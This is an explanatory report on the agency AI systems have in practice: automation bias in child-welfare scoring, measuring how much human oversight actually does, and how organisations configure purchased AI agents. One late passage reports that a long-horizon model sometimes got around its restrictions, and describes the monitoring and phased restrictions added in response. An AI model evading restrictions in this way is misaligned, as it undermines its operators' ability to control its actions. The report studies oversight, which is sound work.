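The agency an AI system has in practice can differ from the agency it has formally. An employee may have the right to overrule the system, under a law or an office rule such as the Danish authority's, but hardly ever use it. Or the employee may overrule the system so often that it has no effect.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A case worker might open an investigation because of a high fraud score and overlook papers that explain the score, or miss an obvious fraud because the score was low. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person using it. Automation bias gives a system more agency in practice than it has formally, and algorithm aversion gives it less.

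De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a cockpit fault, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make automation bias worse. On this evidence, a busy office might approve too many of a signature-checking model's results while distrusting a model that predicts fraud.

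### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Some of the best field evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, staff have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns public records about the people in a report into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor can still decide not to investigate.

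Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had been looking at wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to December 2017. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate and those that already had an open investigation.

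Staff used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but the kinds of reports they chose changed. Among reports whose correct score was high enough for the "mandatory" mark, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They sometimes overrode the tool, though. They investigated 66% of the reports that it marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported these choices. In that range, social workers accepted more than half of the investigated under-scored cases for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

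This is good evidence that trained staff can make up for a score that is too low, but weaker evidence that they can make up for one that is too high. More than half of the mistaken marks still led to an investigation, though nobody knows how many of the wrongly marked families staff would have investigated anyway. Below the top scores, staff showed no clear tendency to discount inflated ones. Many of the errors were small, and the researchers judged staff mainly against the corrected score, which can itself be wrong about a family.

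De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Staff had the access and time to check the original records, where the missing facts were still visible. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. That last advantage disappears as people leave. When other researchers visited the office about five years after launch, only four of the nine call screeners they interviewed said they had done the job without the tool.

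### Why staff followed scores they disagreed with

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, and saw how staff recognised misleading scores. One call screener knew that a father whose record had raised a family's score was in jail and had no contact with the child. Others suspected that a string of reports came from separated parents reporting each other. In another case the score was low, but staff investigated because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative on whom the model had no data.

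But some staff said they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgement. An internal analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the "mandatory" mark. Nobody knew of an official limit, but several people believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. A supervisor said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Supervisors also had to write a reason for each override, which was meant to make them reflect. They found this tedious, and staff who sent feedback about a score were often told why it was right. Some had given up, and staff believed they now disagreed with the tool less often. If so, the tool's effective level of agency had risen, although supervisors still formally made every decision.

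Staff had little help in judging the scores because the county had deliberately told them very little about the model, fearing they would manipulate what they entered. They tried to work out how it scored families by betting on scores and by running the tool with and without a particular relative. Some of their conclusions were wrong. For example, they believed that larger families always scored higher, but extra children lowered the score. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

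The staff and the tool also assessed different risks. Call screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted events over the next two years. A supervisor who turns down a high-scoring report about truancy may therefore be right about the child's immediate safety, even if the tool's prediction is also right. An office that counts every override as a mistake by either the supervisor or the tool will misinterpret its override figures.

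The interviews cover 13 people in one office, so they can't show how often staff gave in to pressure. They do show that staff sometimes agreed with the system for reasons other than trust. Most laboratory experiments would miss this because their participants have no analytics team to worry about.

### Getting the right answer by changing the inputs

Staff who cannot easily overrule a system sometimes change what goes into it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes this happening at a private non-profit that provides child-welfare services under contract to Wisconsin. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings and then interviewed 20 people.

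The organisation had to use a scoring tool called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). Case workers rate a foster child on 104 items, and the tool uses the ratings to recommend mental health services, the level of foster care and the payment to the foster parents. CANS was originally a structured way for professionals to discuss a child's needs, and the trouble started when the state later used the ratings to calculate these recommendations.

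CANS only considered behaviour over the past 30 days, so staff raised one child's scores ahead of the holidays, when the child became severely ill every year and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. They also exaggerated needs when the calculated payment was too low to keep a foster home, because moving a child again can do lasting harm. When the tool recommended a residential centre that had no places, they changed the scores until it recommended somewhere that did. New case workers learned from experienced ones how to do this without raising suspicion.

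Saxena and Guha call this repair work, the extra labour of making a process function after the software has disrupted it. It also gave case workers back some control. The tool officially determined the placement, but in these cases a person chose the placement first and then produced scores to match. An auditor comparing the tool's recommendations with the actual placements would therefore have found very close agreement.

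The workarounds took up case workers' time and caused other problems. Some children were sent to services they didn't need because of their exaggerated scores, and the records no longer described the children accurately. A model later trained on these records would learn the workarounds. Some foster parents also pressed for higher scores to get more money, so not every adjustment was for the child's benefit. The evidence comes from meetings and interviews, and Saxena and Guha do not estimate what share of scores staff changed.

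### Experiments with public officials

In a real office, it is hard to separate trust in software from pressure, habit and workload. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tried to separate them in three experiments, looking for automation bias and selective adherence. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* describes selective adherence as following algorithmic advice when it confirms what the decision-maker already believes.

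Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. A second experiment confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

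The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect may not last.

These results are only partly reassuring. The experiments compared advice from software with advice from an expert, so a person who accepts all advice uncritically would show no automation bias by this measure. An office needs to know whether its staff notice wrong advice, which this comparison doesn't measure.

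### Do people and AI do better together?

On average, experiments have found that a person and an AI system together do worse than the better of the two alone, even though a person with the final say might be expected to keep the system's good answers and correct its bad ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's input.

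People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI system in both, show the pattern:

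| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system. Someone who can barely recognise a fake hotel review has little basis for overruling a model that is better at it. A manager who compared only the reviewers' 69% accuracy with the software and their 55% without it would call the arrangement a success, although the software did better alone.

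Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. They used 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure uses only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI system by itself. This shortfall is larger than the 2024 one, but the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown.

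The newer analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each had a separate part of the task, an arrangement used in only three experiments in the 2024 analysis. This fits the fact-checking test described earlier, where results were best when a language model decided the clear cases and people decided the rest. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are associations across very different studies, and experiments that divide up the work may differ in other ways too.

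The main result also calls for caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent also checked samples, but it could miss some of the same errors. The main result is more credible because it agrees with the 2024 analysis. But neither average can predict how a particular office will do, because results varied greatly between experiments and the participants ranged from doctors to paid online volunteers.

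As AI systems improve, they will outperform staff more often, and giving staff the final say on every case will then tend to reduce accuracy. It may still be justified, because law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues accept. The useful comparison is then between people working with the system and people working alone. But an organisation that gives staff the final say because it expects fewer mistakes has to test that expectation.

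### Can required oversight do harm?

Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can make a bad system easier to adopt. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

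Green's argument begins with evidence that people are poor at overseeing algorithms. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often overruled advice to release defendants before trial, and those overrides increased detention and in some places widened racial gaps. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also notes that organisations usually adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

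A policy that requires human oversight makes people feel safer than they are if the oversight doesn't work. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool for predicting re-arrest, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to guard against them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, defendants need a better safeguard than the discretion of the judge it influences.

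Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system are more responsible than the officers who acted on its match.

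The obvious reply is that oversight fails when organisations do it badly, but can work if reviewers have enough time, independent information and real authority to disagree. Evidence from Allegheny County supports this. Staff there consulted the original records and caught many of the scores that were too low. Saxena and Guha also cite a study by Cheng, Stapleton and others in which staff reduced racial disparities by overriding the same tool's recommendations.

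Green's point about checking a better predictor is also weaker when the person has information the model lacks. A call screener who knows that the father is in jail can tell that this score is too high without being better than the model at forecasting risk in general. Someone who sees only the data the model has already used, and is worse at interpreting it, has little to add, as was probably the case with the fake hotel reviews.

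Authority is the condition that organisations can most easily grant on paper and withhold in practice. Allegheny's supervisors could overrule the tool, but some felt watched when they did. Time for reviews is also at risk, because an office that introduced a model to save staff time will be tempted to shorten them. The theory that people try less hard when a system improves is another reason to doubt that good oversight will last on its own.

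Green accepts that better design might help, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the system's suggestion. But he argues that even perfect reviewers could not fix a system whose purpose is unjust, such as surveillance that violates people's rights, and that their good work would make the system harder to oppose.

He seems right that nobody should accept a system because a document promises human review. His claim that people can't provide reliable oversight is too broad, since the Allegheny staff did it reasonably well for one kind of error. His proposal fits this mixed evidence better than that claim does. Before adopting a system, a public authority would have to justify using it at all and show that people can oversee it, in experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The authority would publish the results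 and seek approval from the public or an elected body, so leaders would have to defend the arrangement before it caused harm.

### Measuring the effective level

The easiest figure for an office to get is how often staff agree with the system, but it is of little use by itself. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations on benefit claims, 20 of them wrong, and case workers in each of three offices overrule it 20 times. All three offices report 98% agreement, regardless of how many of the 20 errors their staff caught.

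| Office | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overruled | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The number of mistakes left after review is the model's mistakes, minus those that staff correct, plus the right answers that staff overturn. Office A has excellent oversight. Office B pays for 1,000 reviews and makes as many mistakes as the model would have made alone. Office C would make fewer mistakes without reviewers. Perhaps its staff approve nearly everything unread and overrule a few claims for show. Green notes that some official guidance gives staff a reason to overrule claims for show, because it treats very frequent agreement with the model as a sign that the decision is really automatic.

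A few overrides can also have large effects. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) showed on a standard dataset that reviewers can significantly change results even when they are allowed to alter only a limited number of recommendations. Suppose an employment service has 1,000 job seekers and 100 places on a training course. If staff replace ten of the people the system recommended with ten others, agreement is still 98%, but a tenth of the places have gone to different people. If all ten who lost their places are over 55, the reviewers have introduced an age bias that the agreement rate does not show. The service should therefore break overrides down by whether they add or remove someone and by group of applicants.

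To find out which of the three offices it resembles, an organisation needs cases where it knows the model was wrong. It can ask a second case worker to decide a random sample without seeing the model's output or the first decision. *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* describes a similar practice in Danish breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists have normally read each image separately. Galsgaard and Buch studied two hospital departments in 2022 and 2023 and concluded that staff developed a new kind of expertise in knowing when to trust, question or override AI. Their 14 respondents can describe that expertise, but measuring how often it works would require a comparison with known answers.

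Random samples contain few mistakes when the model is good. If 2% of its recommendations are wrong, 100 rechecked cases will contain about two mistakes, too few to estimate what share of mistakes the reviewers catch. The office can get more mistakes to test reviewers with by planting cases with deliberately wrong recommendations in the queue. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

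The planted mistakes have to resemble the model's real ones. Staff who catch a claim with an impossible birth date may still miss a plausible but wrong income figure. A sudden flood of errors would also put everyone on guard, so it is better to spread them over several months. Staff should know that the office runs such tests, and someone must remove each planted case before it affects a real claimant. (Invented cases are safer than altered real ones for this reason.)

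Planted errors measure how well people catch mistakes, but not how much the system influences them otherwise. To measure that, the office can hide the system's output in a random share of the cases where doing so is safe. Suppose case workers reach the system's answer in 85% of cases when they can't see it and in 98% when they can. The system then changes the decision in at least 13% of cases, even though a person formally makes every decision. This comes close to measuring the system's effective level of agency. To tell whether the changed decisions are better, the office still needs some cases with known answers.

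Time per review is easy to record and can show when reviewers have an impossible workload. At Allegheny, two supervisors made 14 decisions in 1.5 hours of observation, or about six and a half minutes each, starting from a report that a call screener had already prepared. An average of 20 seconds would have been too short for them to weigh the evidence. But 20 seconds is enough to spot a missing signature, and a long review may just mean a slow computer, so comparing times within one task is more informative. If reviewers spend no longer on cases where the file contradicts the model than on other cases, they probably aren't noticing the contradiction.

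Tracking any of these figures can change the behaviour it measures. Allegheny's analytics team may only have wanted to understand overrides, but some staff took its meetings as a warning to make fewer. An office that reports only the number of overrides can give staff the same impression. It could instead discuss a few overrides each month, including some where the case worker was right to overrule the model.

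An organisation should also record changes to the inputs. In Wisconsin, case workers who wanted a different answer edited the child's scores until the tool produced it, and a count of overrides would have missed these edits.

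## How is the level set when the organisation did not build the model?

Case workers at the Danish Business Authority influenced its models while the lab was still building them. An office that buys an AI agent, a system that plans and acts through software tools, has little opportunity to do this because another company has already trained the agent's general-purpose language model. The office could have a working agent within days, before anyone has discussed how much the agent should do.

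The supplier can also change the model later, and one agent can attempt many tasks. The Danish Signature model can only return three probabilities, so the authority only had to decide how to use them. An agent with a web browser and access to client records could look up an address, fill in a form or write to a client, so the office first has to decide which of these actions to allow.

### What the buyer can set

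A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tools, which are programs it can call to search a database, operate a website or send a message. The tools someone connects to the model therefore set the outer limit of its agency, and other settings narrow it further. The examples below are for an imaginary agent that prepares benefits applications.

| Setting | What it determines | Example |
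|---|---|---|
| Tools | The kinds of action the agent can take | It can fill in web forms but can't send email |
| Permissions | The data and systems that each tool can reach | It can read the records of one case worker's clients but can't change them |
| Approval points | Where the agent has to wait for a person | It stops before it starts a form and again before submission |
| Limits | How much it can do or spend before it has to stop | 40 steps or $1 of computing per application |
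| Logs | What people can reconstruct afterwards | The log shows each page it opened and the source of each entry |

Logs don't restrict the agent, but without them staff can't tell whether the other settings need changing.

An office can also restrict an agent through its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. However, a model told never to submit an application may still do so unless its account lacks the right to submit. For actions that could do serious harm, withholding the right is much safer than relying on an instruction.

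The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses meeting scheduling to show how the level of agency can vary within one task. The software can suggest times and leave the invitations to a person, draft an invitation for approval, or schedule the meeting itself under delegated permissions. One purchased model could probably do all three, so the customer's settings would determine the level.

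Some organisations may never deliberately choose a level of agency. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, notes that agents are increasingly part of everyday office software. An agent added by a software update has the supplier's default level of agency until somebody changes the settings.

### An agent that fills in benefit applications

Nava Labs' *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools* describes an agent designed for a pilot with case workers at the Riverside County Children & Families Commission in California. These case workers help people apply for public benefits. They used to type each client's details into the application by hand, and they asked clients for the same information several times because their systems were not connected. The agent copies the details from the case management system into the form, and the case worker reviews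 the result.

The available data limited what the agent could do even before anyone wrote rules for it. The case management system could pass basic demographic details to other programs, but not everything an application asks for. The designers experimented with giving the agent its own web browser to fill in the forms. Because forms differ in their fields and logic, the designers expected an agent to handle them better than a fixed script would, though less predictably.

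The designers then ruled out two actions. The agent can't determine whether someone is eligible for a programme, although it can point out something odd, such as a man over 70 applying for pregnancy-related support. It also can't submit the application. This was technically possible, but the designers wanted the case worker and client to do it themselves, to preserve trust and accountability.

The case worker reviews any missing information before the agent starts on a form, confirms or corrects entries at key points, and can pause the agent or take over at any time.

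One early mistake shows why a final review of the form may not be enough. The agent saw that a client had a mailing address and answered "No" to the question about homelessness. Case workers objected, because people without a home can still have a mailing address. A hurried reviewer could easily miss the mistake because the answer looks reasonable. The designers now distinguish entries that the agent copied from entries that it inferred. If the agent inferred ten of a form's 60 entries, the case worker knows which ten to question first, though a copied entry can also be wrong if the record is out of date.

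Nava Labs does not explain some of the settings. An agent that operates a browser can usually press any button a person could, so an office should ask whether the software blocks the agent from submitting a form or the agent is only told in its prompt not to submit. The office would also want a step limit, so that the agent hands a form back when a website keeps failing. If a client later disputes an entry, the log should show whether it came from the record, the agent or the case worker.

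The agent does most of the typing in this arrangement, and people make the most important judgements. The design is sensible, but the supplier wrote the account and gives no error rates or time savings, so readers can't tell from it how well the pilot worked.

### How much do organisations let agents do?

Most organisations seem to have given agents little autonomy, at least in 2025. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in use or in a pilot. Sixty of those 86 said how many steps their agent took before a person intervened. For 68% it was at most ten, and for 47% it was fewer than five.

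Step limits make sense because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and any mistake spoils the result. It would complete five steps correctly about 90% of the time, ten steps 82% of the time and 50 steps only 36% of the time. (Real agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so the true decline is probably gentler.)

Limiting the number of steps doesn't restrict what the agent may do in each step, however. Fifty searches of a public register are less risky than one payment. The teams also restricted actions directly. In one company, an agent that investigates software faults writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. In another, the agent has the same access rights as the employee using it. This is convenient, but those rights may be too broad for an agent. A case worker who can open any client's record normally opens one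 for a reason, while an agent could open thousands in an hour.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 fixed the order of the agent's work in advance. One agent, for example, helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it decides for itself only how to carry out each step. Two teams had a second model score the agent's answers. They sent low-scoring answers to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

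Fourteen of the 20 teams used suppliers' models without further training. A newer model could break an agent whose instructions and tests had been written around the old one, so some teams ran both models side by side. An upgrade can also change the effective level of agency even when every permission stays the same. Suppose an office tests each new version on 100 old applications with known correct answers. If the old version made three wrong guesses about households and the new one makes 15, case workers will have to check more, even if the new model is better at most other things.

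Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Data collection ended in November 2025, so agents may well take more steps now.

Usage data shows the level changing as people get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Claude Code users approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

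Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the data doesn't show whether people stepped in soon enough or how many mistakes they missed. Some of the difference may also come from people who disliked the agent and stopped using it before their 750th session. Software is also unusually easy to test, as the company points out, so a benefits office shouldn't expect the same pattern.

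The agent also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. These questions let the user set the level of agency for a single decision, which a fraud score did not allow. They help only if the agent stops at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

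Anthropic also used its own model to classify nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The model sometimes classified actions as involving a person when none was involved, so 73% is an upper bound.

The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and advises governments not to require a person to approve every action. It sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in both positions. But some governments have taken a similar view of approval. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced guidance on agents for public authorities in June. Its *Agentic AI addendum* lists, as one suitable arrangement, an agent that runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed. The agent must produce auditable logs of its reasoning.

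Authorities must also assign responsibility for their agents and make people accountable for the resulting decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency applies this rule to the whole life of a system. In its background material, the agency adds that agents need rollback controls, which let staff undo an agent's actions. Staff can restore an overwritten record, but they can't unsend a letter to a client, so it still makes sense to require approval before the agent sends one. The logs should also cover the agent's actions and the data it used, because a language model's account of its own reasoning can leave out what actually influenced it.

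### Which level do workers want?

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for public authorities in New South Wales, expects people to move from completing tasks to managing agents. Whether employees want this depends on the task. Shao and colleagues surveyed US workers on how much they wanted an AI system to do each of their tasks. Workers favoured this for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. They still generally preferred a high level of human involvement, which the researchers think could cause friction as agents improve.

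The survey also compared what workers wanted to hand over with AI specialists' ratings of what agents could do. Tasks that agents could handle but workers did not want to hand over went into a "red light" zone, and tasks that workers wanted to hand over but agents could not yet do went into another. The researchers matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products address, and 41% of the matches were for tasks that workers had little desire to automate. An organisation that buys its agents may therefore find many products for work its staff would rather keep.

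The specialists rated agents in the first half of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the red-light zone has probably grown. The survey's measure of the level workers wanted is also flawed, because it asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who would gladly hand over a task but doubts an agent could do it would choose a high level of involvement, so the answers mix preference with distrust. A better agent might change the answers of people who distrust agents, but not of people who enjoy the work.

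Chat users can choose the level themselves, and they tend to put in more effort when more is at stake. In the later study of nearly 250,000 conversations with Claude, Shao and colleagues found that conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, such as contracts and regulatory filings. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones.

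But people substantially adapted the output less often when the stakes were highest, in 52% of conversations compared with 60% of those about consequential tasks. In the highest-stakes group, they more often asked for explanations instead. The researchers worry that oversight could weaken where it matters most, though someone who can't competently rewrite a legal contract may be right to ask what it means. The study covers only chat, so it can't show whether people take the same care when an agent acts for them.

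Employees often have to work with a level of agency that somebody else chose. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used at work. These systems supported decisions or scheduled staff. They were not agents built on language models, but similar problems could arise with a purchased agent.

Doctors still made the decisions and were responsible for them. At the banks, software approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the result to customers. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Some bankers knew of circumstances the software did not account for, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster, but had few ways to record them or change the result.

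In the management group, the system's output became the default, and anyone who departed from it had to justify doing so. One worker at a chain said that staff followed the software's assignments for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing as they liked. The software therefore had more agency in practice just after an inspection than it did later.

Lee and colleagues call the bankers' problem an asymmetry between accountability and authority, and an agent's permissions can create the same problem. If the Riverside agent could submit renewals by itself, a case worker might still have to explain to a client why one had failed. The case worker would need to see what the agent had entered and be able to correct it quickly. An office should decide how to provide this before it grants the permission.

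### Changing the level during use

No administrator can foresee every situation in which a permission will apply. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It could summarise discussions, file bug reports and schedule meetings, often without being asked. The company built the agent itself, but the teams were in much the same position as a customer's staff.

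An administrator in each team chose which folders and documents the agent could open. Teams could also list the people it was allowed to message privately, and use a tag to hide a message or document from the agent. The agent still caused trouble while acting within its permissions. One employee had an unfinished poster in a team folder that the agent could read. Nobody had told the agent what was ready to share, and it posted the link when a colleague asked how the poster was going. In another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports.

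Several employees thought an agent should earn its freedom gradually, as a new colleague does. One team gave its agent low-risk tasks inside the team's own chat, where they could easily correct mistakes. This is a reasonable way to start, although success at easy tasks is weaker evidence about an agent than about a person. As one participant noted, the agent was very good at some things and very bad at others, a combination that people rarely show.

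Teams also altered the agent's effective level of agency without changing its settings. Some people moved sensitive conversations, for example about hiring, to chats that the agent couldn't see. One person had stopped trusting the agent and ignored it. In another case, the agent's influence grew by accident because when it replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem and did nothing, even if the reply was useless.

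An administrator can configure an agent correctly and still leave colleagues out of the decision. One person felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us", and another couldn't remember anyone on the team accepting private messages from it, although the list of permitted recipients existed for that purpose. Informal changes were also hard to trace. A participant who told the agent to respond less did not know where it stored the instruction. The Danish authority's evaluation forms are meant to keep changes to thresholds traceable.

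Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people, 11 of them software engineers. The agent's developers are among the co-authors, but separate researchers ran the interviews, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. The study shows what kinds of problem can occur, but not how often.

Sometimes an organisation has to lower the level sharply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited use, the model had sometimes got around its restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

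Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. For example, an agent allowed to open individual client records could end up copying all of them. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the run and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

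The level then rose in stages. OpenAI made the first safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt less often. In a replay of a small set of earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That is a short period, and OpenAI was assessing its own model.

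A customer could copy most of this procedure, including the pause, the new tests and the limited return. OpenAI retrained its model, and the Danish lab retrained one of its own after muting it, but a customer usually couldn't do that. It can often take away some of an agent's tasks and leave the rest. If a new version began to guess wrongly about households, the Riverside office could stop it from answering those questions and still let it fill in names and addresses.

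### How much of the Danish claim carries over?

Asatiani and colleagues argued that the capabilities and constraints of the available AI determine the level of agency. This largely holds for purchased agents. Teams limited agents' steps because the agents were unreliable, the county's data connection restricted what its agent could fill in, and OpenAI withdrew access when its model behaved unexpectedly.

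Capability does not fully determine the level, because organisations also give agents less agency than they could manage. The Riverside designers ruled out submission by the agent to protect trust and accountability, not because the agent was incapable of it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs of Anthropic's programming agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so users' habits and changes to the product probably mattered as well as capability.

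The other part of the claim, that people determine the level while developing the models, needs more revision. When an organisation buys an agent, another company develops the model, probably without knowing about the office's case workers. The people who will use the agent can negotiate only over its configuration, first during setup and again as they learn what it does. The Danish case workers also changed thresholds and muted a model after launch, so the difference is partly one of degree. But the later negotiation matters more for an agent, because nobody can test in advance everything a general-purpose system might attempt.

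This negotiation is also easier to skip, because an administrator can configure an agent without the case workers' help. In *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*, Ackerman (2025) surveyed 44 AI professionals who worked with large North American organisations and found a strong focus on control but little attention to involving the people affected. The sample is small and mostly from the technology industry, but the finding matches the experience of the employee who felt that the agent had been thrust upon the team.

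Customers also have to negotiate with the supplier, which the Danish lab did not have to do for the models it built. A large buyer may get advance notice of model changes, or the right to keep an old version for a few months. A small authority may have to accept the standard contract, but it can still bar the agent from taking any action that staff couldn't undo.
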